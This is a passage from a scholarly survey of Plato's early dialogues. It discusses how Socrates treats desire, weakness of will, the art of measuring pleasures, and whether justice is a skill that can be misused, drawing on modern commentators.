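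Wolfsdorf denies that there is any slide. He thinks Socrates borrows the conventional list of goods and treats health and wealth as real goods throughout, so the only mistakes at issue are about means. A merchant whose ship sinks has done what he thought best but has not got what he wanted, and we need no special theory of desire to see this. *Power, Getting What You Want, and Happiness* (2017) also defends the argument as valid, with "power" and "want" in Polus's ordinary sense. But on Wolfsdorf's reading, the argument has no force against Archelaus, who chose his means well, until Socrates turns to ends.

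Chafets (2021), in *The Good and Its Guises*, makes the condition part of the desire itself, so that people want to do a thing *provided* it is good. Similarly, a collector who wants a painting provided it is genuine doesn't get what she wants if it is a forgery, even if she never finds out. This makes it easier to see how a fact the tyrant doesn't know could frustrate one of his own desires. It doesn't explain why we should think every tyrant's desires come with this condition.

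Brown and Shaw try to supply a reason. When a man heaps scorn on a colleague he has long cherished, a friend may tell him, "You don't really think that!" The friend is appealing to the man's other attitudes, which would lead him to take it back if he thought about it. Socrates does the same to Polus when he tells him that "Polus says" doing what one thinks best is not great power, although Polus has just suggested the opposite. Brown and Shaw extend this from beliefs to desires. In their view, people really want what would seem best to them if they made all their beliefs and desires consistent. Socrates finds that on a little reflection everyone admits to wanting to live well, and to wanting other things, such as wealth or revenge, only on the condition that they live well. Archelaus presumably wanted the throne because he thought a king's life was a good one.

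This is the most convincing of the replies, because it starts from attitudes that the tyrant already has. It is weaker on the link between what people want on reflection and what is really good for them. That link requires that the beliefs and desires that survive examination be correct and that everyone share them. Socrates' evidence is that everyone he has questioned who denied that justice is better for them than injustice has ended up contradicting themselves. Brown and Shaw grant that he hasn't questioned everyone, and they count it as a strength of his view that new cases could overturn it. The obvious worry is a tyrant whose beliefs and desires are consistent with each other and centered on ruling. If such a man is possible, reflection would never uncover a wish to act justly, and he would be doing exactly what he wanted.

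### Skill in the service of bad aims

If Socrates is right, being effective takes more than achieving one's aims. *Desire and Great Power in the Gorgias* distinguishes two questions about anything a tyrant does: whether it is an effective means to his end, and whether the end is worth pursuing. Gorgias' pupils learn, at most, how to answer the first. A patient who wants the wrong drug will get it sooner if he is good at persuading doctors, and he will be worse off for it. Similarly, skill at achieving one's aims counts as power only if the aims are good, and when they are bad, greater skill can do its owner greater harm.

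Socrates doesn't have to deny that the skill exists. Brown and Shaw point out that he later uses "power" both for the ability to do what one sees fit and for the ability to do what one really wants. Archelaus had a great deal of the first kind. Socrates assumes that a man with thoroughly bad aims can scheme his way to a throne, and disputes only whether the man really wanted what he got.

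## The art of measurement and the strength of knowledge, in Plato's Protagoras

The man who telephones his former wife at midnight knows that he will regret it, but the *Meno* doesn't settle whether his knowledge or his longing decides what he does. Socrates addresses this question in Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), where he gives his fullest defence of the strength premise.

Protagoras has conceded to Socrates that wisdom, temperance, justice and piety are much alike, but he still insists that courage is different, since men can be unjust, dissolute and ignorant and yet extremely brave. Socrates tries to refute this and fails. He then seems to change the subject, asking whether someone who lived in pain could be living well (351b).

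### Knowledge dragged about like a slave

Socrates soon asks Protagoras what he thinks of knowledge. Most people, he says, believe that a man can have knowledge and still be ruled by something else, such as passion, pleasure, pain, love or fear. They picture knowledge as a slave dragged about by these things, an image that Aristotle later repeated. Euripides wrote characters who fit this view. Mann and de Harven (2018), in *Pleasure, Pain, and the Unity of the Soul in Plato's Protagoras*, point to his Medea, who understands the evil she is about to do but finds her angry pride stronger than her deliberations. His Phaedra says that people know what is good but fail to do it, some from laziness and others because they prefer a pleasure.

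Protagoras, who teaches wisdom for a living, agrees with Socrates that knowledge can govern a person and says it would be disgraceful for him of all people to deny it. Pasnau (2021), in *Where Socratic Akrasia Meets the Platonic Good*, treats this quick agreement as an argument in its own right, which rests on a very demanding idea of knowledge. In the *Euthydemus*, Socrates says that wisdom never makes a mistake, because otherwise it would not be wisdom. By the same reasoning, anyone who takes the worse course shows that he lacked knowledge. Pasnau finds a similar thought in the Confucian philosopher Wang Yangming (1472–1529), who held that people who "know" but do not act do not yet know.

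If Socrates had stopped there, the strength premise would be true by definition. Weakness of will could still be as common as most people think, as long as we denied that weak-willed people have knowledge. But Socrates admits that most people would not be persuaded, and he proposes to argue with them. Since they are absent, he questions an imaginary crowd, and Protagoras answers for it.

### Pleasure and pain as the only scale

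Socrates begins with what the crowd would call being overcome by pleasure, as when a man gives in to food, drink or sex although he knows it is bad. Socrates asks what is bad about it. The crowd would point to the disease and poverty that come later, not the enjoyment itself, and disease and poverty are bad because they bring pain and shut out other pleasures. The same reasoning applies to painful things that people call good, such as military training, surgery and starvation diets. People put up with them for the sake of health, wealth, power or the safety of their city, and they value those things because they end in pleasure or in relief from pain. Socrates asks whether the crowd can name any other end they have in view when they call something good, and Protagoras thinks they can't.

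This is hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. Protagoras resisted this view when Socrates first raised it, saying that a pleasant life is good only if one takes pleasure in honourable things. Socrates tells the crowd that they may still withdraw their agreement if they can name another good, because the rest of the argument depends on it.

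A modern reader might name knowledge, or the welfare of a friend, as an end other than pleasure. In *Sex, Wealth, & Courage*, Storey (2018) argues that the crowd can't do this because they value health, wealth and power as all-purpose means to a good life but have never asked what makes a life good. Pleasure is therefore the only end they can name when challenged. If Storey is right, their answer shows how little they have thought about the question and is poor evidence that pleasure is the only good.

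### Overcome by the good

Suppose a man drinks tonight for a pleasure of 4, knowing that it will cause him a pain of 9 tomorrow. On the hedonist view, drinking is bad for him by 5. Most people would say that he knew this and drank anyway because pleasure overcame him. Socrates replies that if "pleasure" and "good" name the same thing, we can substitute one for the other. Their explanation then becomes that the man did what he knew to be bad because he was overcome by the *good*.

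Socrates imagines a rude stranger who laughs at this and asks whether the good was worthy of conquering the bad. Clearly it was not, or drinking would not have been a mistake. The good can be unworthy only if it is smaller or less numerous than the bad. So "being overcome" means accepting more bad in exchange for less good, say 9 units for 4. Socrates then repeats the statement with "painful" in place of "bad". Now the man accepts 9 units of pain, knowing there are 9, because 4 units of pleasure overcame him.

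Scholars disagree about why it is ridiculous to say that someone is overcome by pleasure. Wolfsdorf (2006), in *The Ridiculousness of Being Overcome by Pleasure*, surveys the answers. David Gallop thought that the crowd contradict themselves, because being overcome turns out to be a kind of ignorance, and so the man both knows and does not know that drinking is bad. Gerasimos Santas thought that their explanation conflicts with a psychological law that everyone seeks the most pleasure. M. Dyson thought that the statement was merely silly and that Socrates never says why. Wolfsdorf himself finds a contradiction in the exchange with the stranger. If the good overcomes the bad, the act must contain more good than bad, but it was a mistake only if it contained more bad than good.

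This is a contradiction only if whatever overcomes a thing must exceed it in value. The crowd have not agreed to that, and Socrates says that the pleasure did not deserve to win, which is compatible with its winning. They mean that the pleasure moved the man with more force than its value warranted, and the arithmetic does not rule this out. Gregory Vlastos, whose 1969 article Wolfsdorf discusses, also saw no contradiction in choosing an act one knows to be bad on the whole for the sake of some particular good in it.

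Socrates' substitution of "good" for "pleasant" is questionable too. When two names stand for one thing, swapping them keeps a plain statement true, but it can ruin an explanation. If the brick that broke a window was the oldest brick in town, then the oldest brick in town broke the window, but its age doesn't explain why the window broke. Similarly, the pleasure of drinking may be a good, yet move the man because it is pleasant and close at hand. "Overcome by the good" sounds absurd partly because it leaves out the feature that moved him.

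Swapping one name for another can also turn a true report of what someone knows into a false one. Oedipus knew that he was married to Jocasta without knowing that he was married to his mother. The man may likewise know that drinking is bad for him without knowing that it is painful on balance, unless he already accepts that these are the same. Socrates can make the swap against this crowd because they have just accepted that, but his result then applies only to people who share their view.

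### Sizes seen near and far

Socrates expects the crowd to object that a pleasure now is very different from a pleasure or pain later. He replies that the two can differ only in how much pleasure or pain they contain. Someone good at weighing would put both near and distant pleasures and pains on the scales and see which side was heavier.

Socrates suggests that people misjudge pleasures and pains for the same reason that they misjudge sizes by eye. Things look larger and sounds seem louder from close up than from far away. Suppose that living well depended on choosing large things and avoiding small ones. The "power of appearance" would then lead us astray, making us change our minds and regret our choices, while an art of measurement would cancel its effect by showing us the truth. Since living well in fact depends on choosing correctly among pleasures and pains, we need an art that measures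 those, and such an art is a kind of knowledge. So what people call being overcome by pleasure is really ignorance, as when the drinker judges 9 units of pain tomorrow to be less than 4 units of pleasure now because the pain is further away.

A simple modern formula shows how distance in time could reverse a preference. Let V = A/(1 + D), where A is the real size of a benefit, D is the number of days until it arrives, and V is how large it looks now. Suppose a woman can choose between a benefit of 40 units on one day and a benefit of 100 units four days later.

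| Days until the smaller benefit | How large the 40 looks | How large the 100 looks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40/11 = 3.6 | 100/15 = 6.7 |
| 2 | 40/3 = 13.3 | 100/7 = 14.3 |
| 1 | 40/2 = 20 | 100/6 = 16.7 |
| 0 | 40/1 = 40 | 100/5 = 20 |

Ten days ahead, she prefers to wait for the 100. Her preference flips between two days and one day before the 40 arrives, and on the day itself the 40 looks twice as large as the 100. Her preference would not flip if the formula shrank every benefit by the same percentage for each day of delay. Someone with the measuring art would compare the real sizes and prefer the 100 to the 40 every day.

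Socrates gives no weight to nearness in time. Mann and de Harven raise the objection that some preference for the present is reasonable, for instance because a distant benefit may never arrive. They think his argument survives as long as *some* such preferences are mistakes. The woman's reversal looks like a mistake, since only the date from which she views the two benefits has changed.

The art need not remove the false appearance. Storey notes that Plato describes the appearance as losing its authority, using a word that he applies in the *Crito* to a court's verdict that people ignore. The 40 may still look larger, just as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal, but the woman who can measure no longer relies on how it looks.

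Storey also doubts that the art is mainly a matter of calculating correctly. He thinks the crowd don't measure at all. They can see at once why a drink is worth having but have only a vague idea of why health is, so they can't compare the two in a common unit. The drinker correctly believes that he should stop, but he can't say what makes this true, and he abandons the belief under pressure. On this reading, the art is more useful but much harder to acquire, because it would have to include an understanding of what is worth having, which Socrates and his partners usually fail to find.

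### Whether desire follows the measurement

"How large it looks" in the table could mean the woman's estimate of what each benefit is worth. If so, measuring will correct the estimate and she will wait for the 100. But it could also mean how strongly she wants each benefit, and then she can know that 100 is more than 40 and still take the 40. Socrates' argument depends on the figures being estimates, whereas the crowd think that desire can grow without any change in the estimate. The formula fits both views, and deciding between them would take evidence about how people behave, such as experiments on temptation.

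Vlastos closed this gap with two principles, which Clark sets out in *The Strength of Knowledge in Plato's Protagoras*. The first is that anyone who knows that one thing is better than another will want it more, and the second is that anyone who wants it more will choose it. The second is close to a truism, at least if we judge the strength of a desire by what the person does. But the crowd deny the first, and Socrates states neither principle while arguing with them.

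Some scholars find a similar assumption at 356b–c, where Socrates says that one must take the more pleasant course. But the Greek can equally mean that one *should* take it, and Wolfsdorf and Clark both think the context favours "should". On that reading, the passage gives a rule for choosing and does not show what people will actually choose.

Clark suggests that Socrates needs only a weaker assumption, that nobody knowingly ruins their own life. Socrates keeps saying that measurement would *save* our lives. Someone who had the art of measurement and ignored it would be ruining her life, which she does not want to do. So she must not realise what is at stake, which means she lacks the art. This explains the talk of salvation well, but it works only if every choice determines whether a whole life goes well, and a choice that leads to one hangover is unlikely to do that. Clark grants that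 the argument does not distinguish between being right regularly and being right every time.

Pasnau thinks that hedonism itself fills the gap in the argument, but only if it means that all goods are of one kind and differ only in amount, not just that they share one scale. A smaller good would then have no special appeal with which to tempt anyone. A shared scale does not rule out such temptation. Everything a shopper buys has a price in the same currency, yet she may find shoes irresistible while knowing that other things are worth more. But if a nurse offers a blood donor two equally good needles, one of which hurts more, it is hard to make sense of the donor choosing the more painful one, because it has nothing to recommend it that the other lacks.

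The example is persuasive, but it compares two needles that both go in now. If the donor had to choose between a mild jab today and a sharper one next week, she might understandably choose the later one, just as people postpone visits to the dentist. Socrates may be right that nearness adds nothing to the value of a thing, but it could still increase the thing's influence on what we choose.

Most people also don't experience all goods as being of one kind, as Pasnau accepts. Chocolate, wine and philosophical conversation attract people in different ways, and someone who agrees in theory that only pleasure matters can still be swayed by the particular appeal of one of them. He therefore limits the conclusion to people who, in every choice they make, can look past such differences to the single value underneath.

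### Knowledge or belief

Socrates seems to claim more than this. At 358b–c, after turning from the crowd back to the sophists, he says that if the pleasant is good, no one who knows *or believes* that something better is possible will carry on with what he is doing.

Wolfsdorf takes the sentence literally. On his reading, everyone does what they believe is best, and people with knowledge differ only in that their beliefs are true, so they actually get what is best. But then knowledge has no special strength, because a fool acts just as firmly on a false belief. Terry Penner therefore takes the strength of knowledge to be its stability. People always act on what they think best at that moment, but someone with a mere belief may change his mind as a temptation such as cake gets closer, whereas someone with knowledge thinks the same before, during and after. Wolfsdorf objects that Socrates draws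 this contrast between stable knowledge and unstable belief in the *Meno*, and that it plays no significant part in the *Protagoras*.

Clark points out that belief comes up only after the argument with the crowd is over. He concludes that this argument shows only that knowledge is strong. Pasnau gets a similar result from the sentence that follows, in which Socrates says that giving in to oneself is nothing but ignorance and controlling oneself is nothing but wisdom. On the usual reading, nobody ever gives in to himself, so even fools have self-control. Pasnau finds it more natural to suppose that people do give in, out of ignorance.

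This narrower result is enough for the argument from knowledge to virtue, and it is easier to believe. Sermamoglou-Soulmaidi (2025), in *The Power of Knowledge in Plato's Protagoras (352a8-358e6)*, defends it by arguing that someone who knows what is good for her, whether that good is near or far off, can plausibly be expected to act on that knowledge even against a strong desire. But the more this knowledge has to include, such as a steady grasp of value in every choice and immunity to appearances, the less surprising it is that people who have it act well, and the less likely it is that anyone has it.

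### Brickhouse and Smith on appetite

In Socrates' account, a pleasure misleads people because it is near. He says little about hunger, thirst or lust, and scholars disagree about what part they play. *On Becoming Fearful Quickly* (Lightbody 2023) describes the view of Penner and Naomi Reshotko that appetites only supply information. On their view, if a man believes that eating a pastry is the best thing he can do, his general desire for what is best becomes a desire for the pastry, and the only way to change what he does is to change his opinion. Reshotko compares appetites to sense impressions, which help people form a judgement but have no effect on one they have already formed.

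Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith give appetites more power in *Socratic Moral Psychology* (2010), which Gómez-Lobo quotes in a review. They agree that people always do what they think is best for themselves. But on their account, some appetites aim only at pleasure and make their objects look like real benefits. Unless a person keeps these appetites in check, they erode his ability to judge what is good for him, and the more he indulges them, the less critically he accepts what they present as good. This would explain why two people sitting equally close to the same bottle can find it unequally tempting, a difference that distance alone can't account for.

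Brickhouse and Smith offer this account as an alternative to the usual intellectualist reading of Socrates. Gómez-Lobo replies that it is still a form of intellectualism, because the appetites lead a person to act by spoiling his beliefs, and Brickhouse and Smith concede that he never acts against what he believes at that moment. Gómez-Lobo also finds the evidence thin. Socrates' remarks to Callicles about unrestrained passions fit the account, but in the other early dialogues Socrates doesn't seem to connect the passions with false beliefs about the good.

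Storey objects to their related claim that people can desire things they believe to be bad as long as they never willingly act on those desires. Socrates defines fear as an expectation of evil (358d), which makes it a kind of belief, and Storey thinks Socrates would treat appetite and anger the same way. This is reasonable evidence, though fear is the easiest case to treat as a belief, and it is harder to see what belief thirst would be.

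This disagreement matters for the argument from knowledge to virtue. On Penner's account, the pastry-eater needs only a better opinion, but on Brickhouse and Smith's, a man with unruly appetites might have to discipline them before anyone could teach him what is good for him, even if nothing could overpower that knowledge once he had it.

### Courage as knowledge

Socrates now returns to Protagoras' claim that courage is unlike the other virtues (359a–360e). The sophists have agreed that fear is the expectation of evil, although Prodicus calls this dread, not fear. They have also agreed that no one willingly goes towards what he thinks is evil. It follows that brave men do not go towards things they consider dreadful. Brave men and cowards alike go towards what they feel confident about. Protagoras protests that they go towards opposite things, because brave men are willing to go to war and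 cowards are not.

Socrates asks whether going to war is honourable, and Protagoras says it is. They have already agreed that honourable actions are good and that what is good is pleasant, so cowards who refuse to go to war are refusing something better and pleasanter. Cowards can't be doing this knowingly, because that would contradict the earlier agreements. They refuse because they are ignorant of what is dreadful and what is not. Since this ignorance makes them cowards, it is cowardice. Courage is the opposite of cowardice, so courage is wisdom about what is dreadful and what is not. Plato has Protagoras nod to these last steps more and more reluctantly until he falls silent and tells Socrates to finish by himself.

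The coward measures badly, seeing the wounds as near and large and the disgrace of running away as distant and small. Storey adds that a soldier who sees a sword coming at him has little attention left for anything else, which is why he may regret his flight as soon as he is safe. Mann and de Harven apply the result to Hector, the Trojan hero traditionally thought to have been destroyed by his own courage. If courage is knowledge, nobody can have too much of it, and Hector's mistake was to misjudge the value of glory in battle.

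The argument about courage leaves out the soldier who correctly judges that he should stand his ground but runs away anyway. No such soldier exists if the strength premise is true, so the argument is no stronger than the one about pleasure. It also relies on the benefit premise. Protagoras grants without discussion that whatever is honourable is good, but someone could well think that dying for his city is honourable and also very bad for him.

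Some readers, including Roslyn Weiss, find the claim that going to war is pleasant so absurd that they conclude Plato must have meant it to discredit hedonism. Storey replies that Socrates uses the claim to reach a conclusion he sincerely accepts, the unity of the virtues. Storey thinks Socrates means that there are pleasures besides those of food, drink and sex, and that acting well is one of them, though it does not look pleasant to people who have no experience of it.

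At the end of the dialogue, Socrates remarks that he and Protagoras have switched positions. Socrates had doubted that anyone can teach virtue, but he is now arguing that all of it is knowledge, which would make it teachable. Protagoras, who claims to teach virtue, has been insisting that it is almost anything but knowledge.

### Whether Socrates accepts hedonism

In the *Gorgias* and the *Republic*, Socrates rejects the view that pleasure is the good, so his arguing from it in the *Protagoras* is surprising. According to Mann and de Harven, Vlastos took Socrates to be a hedonist in 1956 but sided with opponents of that reading in 1969, when he attributed the full doctrine only to the crowd and denied that the argument against weakness of will depends on it.

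Wolfsdorf reports that most commentators now deny that Plato endorses hedonism, and he strongly agrees. Plato thought that popular leaders were corrupting Athens by giving people whatever pleased them, and he would hardly have adopted the crowd's idea of the good. Wolfsdorf thinks Plato is mocking the sophists, who are so pleased to hear that everyone needs lessons that they all agree to the crowd's view, which Protagoras had earlier been too respectable to accept. Clark sees little evidence either way within the dialogue, but he is struck by the contrast with the *Phaedo*, where the philosopher pursues wisdom instead of weighing pleasures.

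Storey is more willing to call Socrates a hedonist, because pleasures of virtue would remove much of the conflict with the other dialogues. But these pleasures cause a difficulty for the art of measurement, because Socrates inferred that war is pleasant from the premise that it is honourable and good. A soldier unsure whether to fight could not decide by measuring the pleasure, since he would already have to know that fighting was good to know that it was pleasant.

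Mann and de Harven avoid this problem by attributing to Socrates only the conditional claim that *if* the pleasant is the good, then being overcome by pleasure is ignorance. He can accept that without accepting hedonism, and they think any other single aim would work as well as pleasure. Pasnau likewise treats pleasure as a stand-in for whatever the one true value turns out to be. This seems the best reading, because the "if" is in the text. But pleasure gave people a rough idea of what to measure. Without it, Socrates would have to say what the single good is, how it comes in larger and smaller amounts, and why someone who recognised it would want nothing else more. He leaves the question of what this art is for another time (357b), and Pasnau thinks Plato spent the rest of his career trying to answer it.

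## Skill that can be used for good or ill, in the Hippias Minor and Republic I

Socrates told Protagoras that an art of measuring pleasures and pains would save our lives. But someone who could measure pain exactly would also know exactly how to cause it. Many crafts have this double use, such as medicine, where knowledge of drugs is as useful for poisoning people as for curing them. If virtue is knowledge of the same kind, a person can know what is just and still act unjustly. Socrates himself makes this case most fully in Plato's *Hippias Minor* (trans. H. N. Fowler, 1926).

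### The liar and three times seven hundred

Hippias of Elis, a sophist, claims to excel at nearly everything. He once went to Olympia wearing only things he had made himself, including his ring and sandals. Having just given a lecture on Homer, he tells Socrates that Homer made Achilles truthful and simple, and Odysseus wily and false. He thinks the truthful man and the false man are complete opposites.

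Socrates gets Hippias to agree that false people have the power to deceive, and that they do it through intelligence, knowing what they are doing. A man has power, in this sense, if he can do a thing whenever he wishes. Socrates then turns to arithmetic, at which Hippias thinks himself the best. Hippias could give the right answer to three times seven hundred faster than anyone. He could also give a wrong answer every time, if he wanted to. An ignorant man could not, because he might tell the truth by accident, for example if he thought the answer was 2,400 and said 2,100 in order to deceive.

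So the good calculator has the most power to speak both falsely and truly about numbers. Socrates finds the same in geometry and astronomy, and challenges Hippias to name any field in which the truthful man and the false man are different people. Hippias can't think of one. It seems to follow that Achilles and Odysseus are alike.

Being able to lie doesn't make anyone a liar, and J. J. Mulhern accused Socrates of switching between words for what a man is able to do and words for how he typically behaves. Weiss (1981), in *Ο 'Αγαθός As Ό Δυνατός in the Hippias Minor* ("the good man as the able man"), denies this. She takes "false" to mean "skilled at speaking falsely" throughout, a sense that Hippias accepted when he equated falseness with wiliness and granted that false people have power. On her reading the argument is valid and its conclusion is modest: the person most skilled at lying about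 a subject is also the one most skilled at telling the truth about it. Even this is awkward for the view that virtue is knowledge, because Hippias' knowledge of arithmetic doesn't determine whether he will lie or tell the truth about it.

### Failing on purpose

Hippias then defends Achilles by appealing to his motives. Achilles says false things, since he tells Odysseus that he will sail home in the morning and then tells Ajax that he will stay. Hippias attributes this to the army's plight and Achilles' good heart, whereas Odysseus, he says, lies by design. Socrates replies that Odysseus must then be the better man, because they have just found willing liars to be better than unwilling ones. Hippias is shocked and objects that people forgive those who do wrong unwittingly, and that the laws are much harsher on those who do it willingly.

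Socrates admits that he keeps changing his mind about whether people who do wrong willingly are better than those who do it unwillingly. He says he is currently suffering an attack of believing that they are, and he asks Hippias to cure him by answering questions (373c–376c).

A runner who runs slowly on purpose is a better runner than one who can't go any faster, and a wrestler who lets himself be thrown is better than one who can't stay on his feet. Hippias would rather have feet that limp when he wants them to than feet that limp against his will. The same is true of the mind. An archer who misses on purpose has a better mind for archery than one who misses by mistake, and a doctor who harms patients on purpose knows more medicine than one who harms them by accident.

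When Socrates asks whether our own souls are better if they do wrong willingly, Hippias says it would be terrible if that were so. Socrates then offers an argument for it:

1. Justice is a power of the soul, or knowledge, or both.
2. So the soul with more power or knowledge is more just, and is the better soul.
3. This soul is also more able to do both fine and shameful things.
4. So when it acts unjustly it does so willingly, while a bad soul does so unwillingly.
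5. A good man is one who has a good soul.
6. Therefore the man who does wrong willingly, "if there be such a man", is the good man.

Hippias says he can't agree, and Socrates answers that he can't agree with himself either.

Many readers have objected that the argument uses "good" in two senses. W. K. C. Guthrie thought that Socrates moves from being good at something to being morally good. Weiss replies that the word means "skilled" throughout, because Socrates names justice as the thing the good man is skilled at. Hannan (2021), in *The Socratic Paradoxes and Plato's Epistemology*, also denies the equivocation. She says that a runner who throws a race for a bribe may be corrupt, but he is still a better runner than someone who could never have won.

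Weiss adds that Socrates never says it is better to *do* wrong willingly, since he is ranking the doers, not their deeds. He also makes the ranking easier to accept by asking about minds instead of people. If he had asked Hippias to choose between a doctor who prescribes the wrong drug on purpose and one who does so by mistake, Hippias might not have known which to prefer. It is much easier to say which doctor has the better mind for medicine. Socrates moves from the better soul to the better man only in the case of justice.

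This may clear Socrates of equivocation, but it doesn't make his conclusion any easier to believe. We can call the bribed runner a better runner and still condemn him, because honesty and speed are separate standards. With justice, we have no second standard to appeal to. A magistrate who knows exactly which verdict is just is also well placed to deliver an unjust one that looks just. If justice is only this knowledge, she remains just while convicting an innocent man for money, and she is more just than a colleague who convicts him by mistake. Hardly anyone would accept that. Either justice is not knowledge of this kind, or no such magistrate could exist.

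### The just man as a thief

Xenophon gives a version of the same puzzle in the *Memorabilia* (IV.2.19–20), where Socrates questions the young Euthydemus. Someone who misspells words on purpose is more literate than someone who misspells them by mistake, since he can spell correctly when he chooses. If there is knowledge of justice as there is of letters, then a man who deceives his friends on purpose knows more about justice than one who deceives them by accident, and so he seems more just. But Euthydemus has just said that deliberate deception is more unjust. Weiss points out that the deception in Xenophon's example is harmful, so the deceiver's superiority can't come from any good the deception does.

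In the first book of Plato's *Republic* (trans. Paul Shorey, 1930), Polemarchus defends a saying of the poet Simonides, which he takes to mean that justice is helping friends and harming enemies. Socrates asks what the just man is an expert in (the argument concludes at 333e–334b). Doctors are useful in sickness and pilots at sea, but the only peacetime use Polemarchus can find for the just man is looking after money that nobody is using.

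In Republic I, Socrates argues to Polemarchus that experts in guarding something tend to be experts in attacking it too. The boxer who is best at landing blows is also best at guarding against them. Whoever knows best how to guard against a disease also knows best how to give it to someone without being caught, and a good guardian of an army is good at stealing the enemy's plans. So if the just man is an expert at guarding money, he is also an expert at stealing it. Socrates suggests that Polemarchus got this idea from Homer, who admires Autolycus, a relative of Odysseus, for his thieving and perjury. Polemarchus says he no longer knows what he meant.

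A page later Socrates argues in the opposite direction. He says just people cannot use their justice to make others unjust, any more than musicians can use music to make people unmusical or heat can make things cold. By the standard of the earlier argument, music is a bad example, because a teacher who wanted to ruin a pupil could use her knowledge of music to do it. Heat is a better example, since it can only warm things. If justice can never do harm, it must resemble heat more than music or medicine, and Aristotle later made a similar point.

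### If nobody does wrong willingly

The words "if there be such a man" suggest a way to avoid the conclusion that a good man would do wrong willingly. If all wrongdoing is unwilling, as Socrates argues in the *Gorgias*, then no such man exists, even if anyone who did wrong willingly would be good.

The desire premise could explain why nobody acts unjustly on purpose, even though people misspell words and lose races on purpose. The runner has a reason to lose because he wants the bribe more than he wants to win. If everyone wants above all for their own life to go well, nobody has a similar reason to live badly on purpose. Hannan reports that Jones and Sharma defend Socrates along these lines. On their account, nobody can promote their own interests by acting unjustly, so an expert in justice will see this and always act justly.

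This defence needs the benefit premise, and it also concedes a good deal, since the expert in justice could still use her knowledge justly or unjustly, like any other expert. She uses it justly because she wants her own good.

Scholars disagree about whether Socrates has this answer in mind and how seriously he takes the argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the conclusion follows from premises that Hippias supports, such as the claim that Odysseus does wrong willingly, but not from anything Socrates affirms elsewhere. Weiss likewise thinks the argument is aimed at Hippias and his commitments.

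Balaban (2008), in *The moral intellectualism of Plato's Socrates*, thinks that Socrates sincerely believes both that willing liars are better than people who go wrong through ignorance and that nobody lies willingly. It follows that there are no liars, only people who know and people who don't. The ignorant are unable to lie, and the wise are unlikely to let desires or emotions mislead them. This reading has the merit of taking Socrates at his word, but in the *Hippias Minor* both he and Hippias assume that Hippias could give a wrong answer about three times seven hundred whenever he liked.

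Hannan thinks Socrates is genuinely undecided. He says he goes back and forth, and she takes this to mean that he is drawn to two views. One is that in many fields, failing on purpose shows greater ability. The other is that we seem right to be more lenient towards people who do injustice unwillingly. He could keep both if no one is ever willingly unjust. On her reading, the puzzle gives him a reason to adopt this claim, which he did not already hold as a settled doctrine. She cites his remark at his trial that unwilling wrongdoers need teaching and don't belong in court, which would be odd if he already thought all wrongdoers were unwilling.

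One might still wonder why we should be more lenient towards some wrongdoers than others if they all act unwillingly. Hannan imagines two diners who leave a restaurant without paying. One thought she had paid, while the other knew she hadn't but did not know what justice required of her. Both acted in ignorance, but the second diner's ignorance is more serious and so may call for a harsher response.

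Hannan's interpretation best explains Socrates' remarks about his own confusion. Its weakness is that Socrates never states the solution she attributes to him, so she has to infer it from a single "if".

### Whether justice is a craft

Another way to avoid the argument's conclusion is to deny that justice is the kind of knowledge that doctors and people skilled at calculation have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument treats both good and bad actions as products of a craft. If they were, good conduct would be teachable, which Socrates doubts.

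Hannan finds a hint of this escape in Plato's choice of words. Socrates calls justice *epistēmē*, knowledge, but switches to *technē*, craft, when he describes the soul that does wrong willingly. She concludes that Plato has begun to look for a stronger kind of knowledge, one that would rule out misuse. Weiss sees no change of meaning, because Socrates never distinguishes the two words in this dialogue and applies both to Hippias' accomplishments. Weiss seems right. Socrates has just said that in all the crafts *and* sciences the better mind is the one that errs on purpose, so calling justice *epistēmē* would not be enough to exempt it.

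Giving up the comparison with crafts would also weaken Socrates' case, because the comparison made his claim that virtue is knowledge easier to accept. He would then have to describe a kind of knowledge unlike medicine or arithmetic and explain why nobody can misuse it.

### A knowledge of how to use everything else

Socrates comes closest to doing so in Plato's *Euthydemus*, which is named after a sophist, not Xenophon's young man. He tries to persuade a boy called Cleinias to pursue wisdom (280b–282a). He argues that wealth, health and good looks do us no good unless we use them, just as a carpenter gains nothing from his tools and timber if he never does any carpentry. We also have to use them rightly, because using a thing wrongly does more harm than leaving it alone, and knowledge shows us the right way to use them.

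Without that knowledge, a person is better off with fewer advantages. A foolish rich man can do more than a foolish poor man, so he makes more mistakes and is more miserable. Socrates applies this even to courage and self-control, since a coward does less than a brave man and has fewer chances to go wrong. He concludes that wisdom is the only thing good in itself and ignorance the only thing bad. Other things are worth having when wisdom guides them, but worse than their opposites when ignorance does.

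Later in the dialogue (288d–292e) he extends the argument to skills. Knowing how to turn rocks into gold, or even how to make people immortal, would be worthless to people who didn't know how to use the gold or the immortality. So people need a knowledge that combines making a thing with using it. Lyre-makers don't have it, because they make instruments for other people to play. Generals don't have it either, because they capture a city and then hand it over to the politicians, much as quail-hunters hand their birds to quail-keepers. The best candidate is a "kingly art", which would take over the products of all the other arts and direct their use.

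The kingly art, if it exists, might solve the puzzle of the *Hippias Minor*. A doctor can misuse medicine because it covers how to cure or kill a patient, but not whether it would be better for him to live. The kingly art would cover that question. Someone who had this art could not misuse it through ignorance of what it is for, because the art consists in knowing that.

Someone who had the kingly art could still misuse it if she knew what was best and wanted something else. She would know better than anyone how to waste a fortune or ruin a city. To rule this out, Socrates still needs the desire and strength premises.

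Medicine produces health and farming produces food, but Socrates worries that he can't say what the kingly art produces. It must be something good, and he and Cleinias have agreed that nothing is good except some kind of knowledge. That excludes wealth, freedom and civil peace, so the art must make people wise and good. But it doesn't teach them shoemaking or carpentry, so he still has to say what it makes them good at. Perhaps they become good at making other people good, who then do the same for others, but then nobody in the series turns out to be good at anything in particular. Socrates says it was like being in a labyrinth, where they thought they had reached the end and found themselves back at the beginning.

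The regress would stop if the kingly art aimed at some good besides knowledge. Happiness is the natural candidate, since Socrates began with everyone's wish to prosper and recommended wisdom as the way to do it. He would then have to say what a happy life contains apart from wisdom, and in the *Euthydemus* he doesn't. He explains that knowledge that can't be misused would stand above all the other arts, but he doesn't say what a person who had it would know.

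### Aristotle's answer

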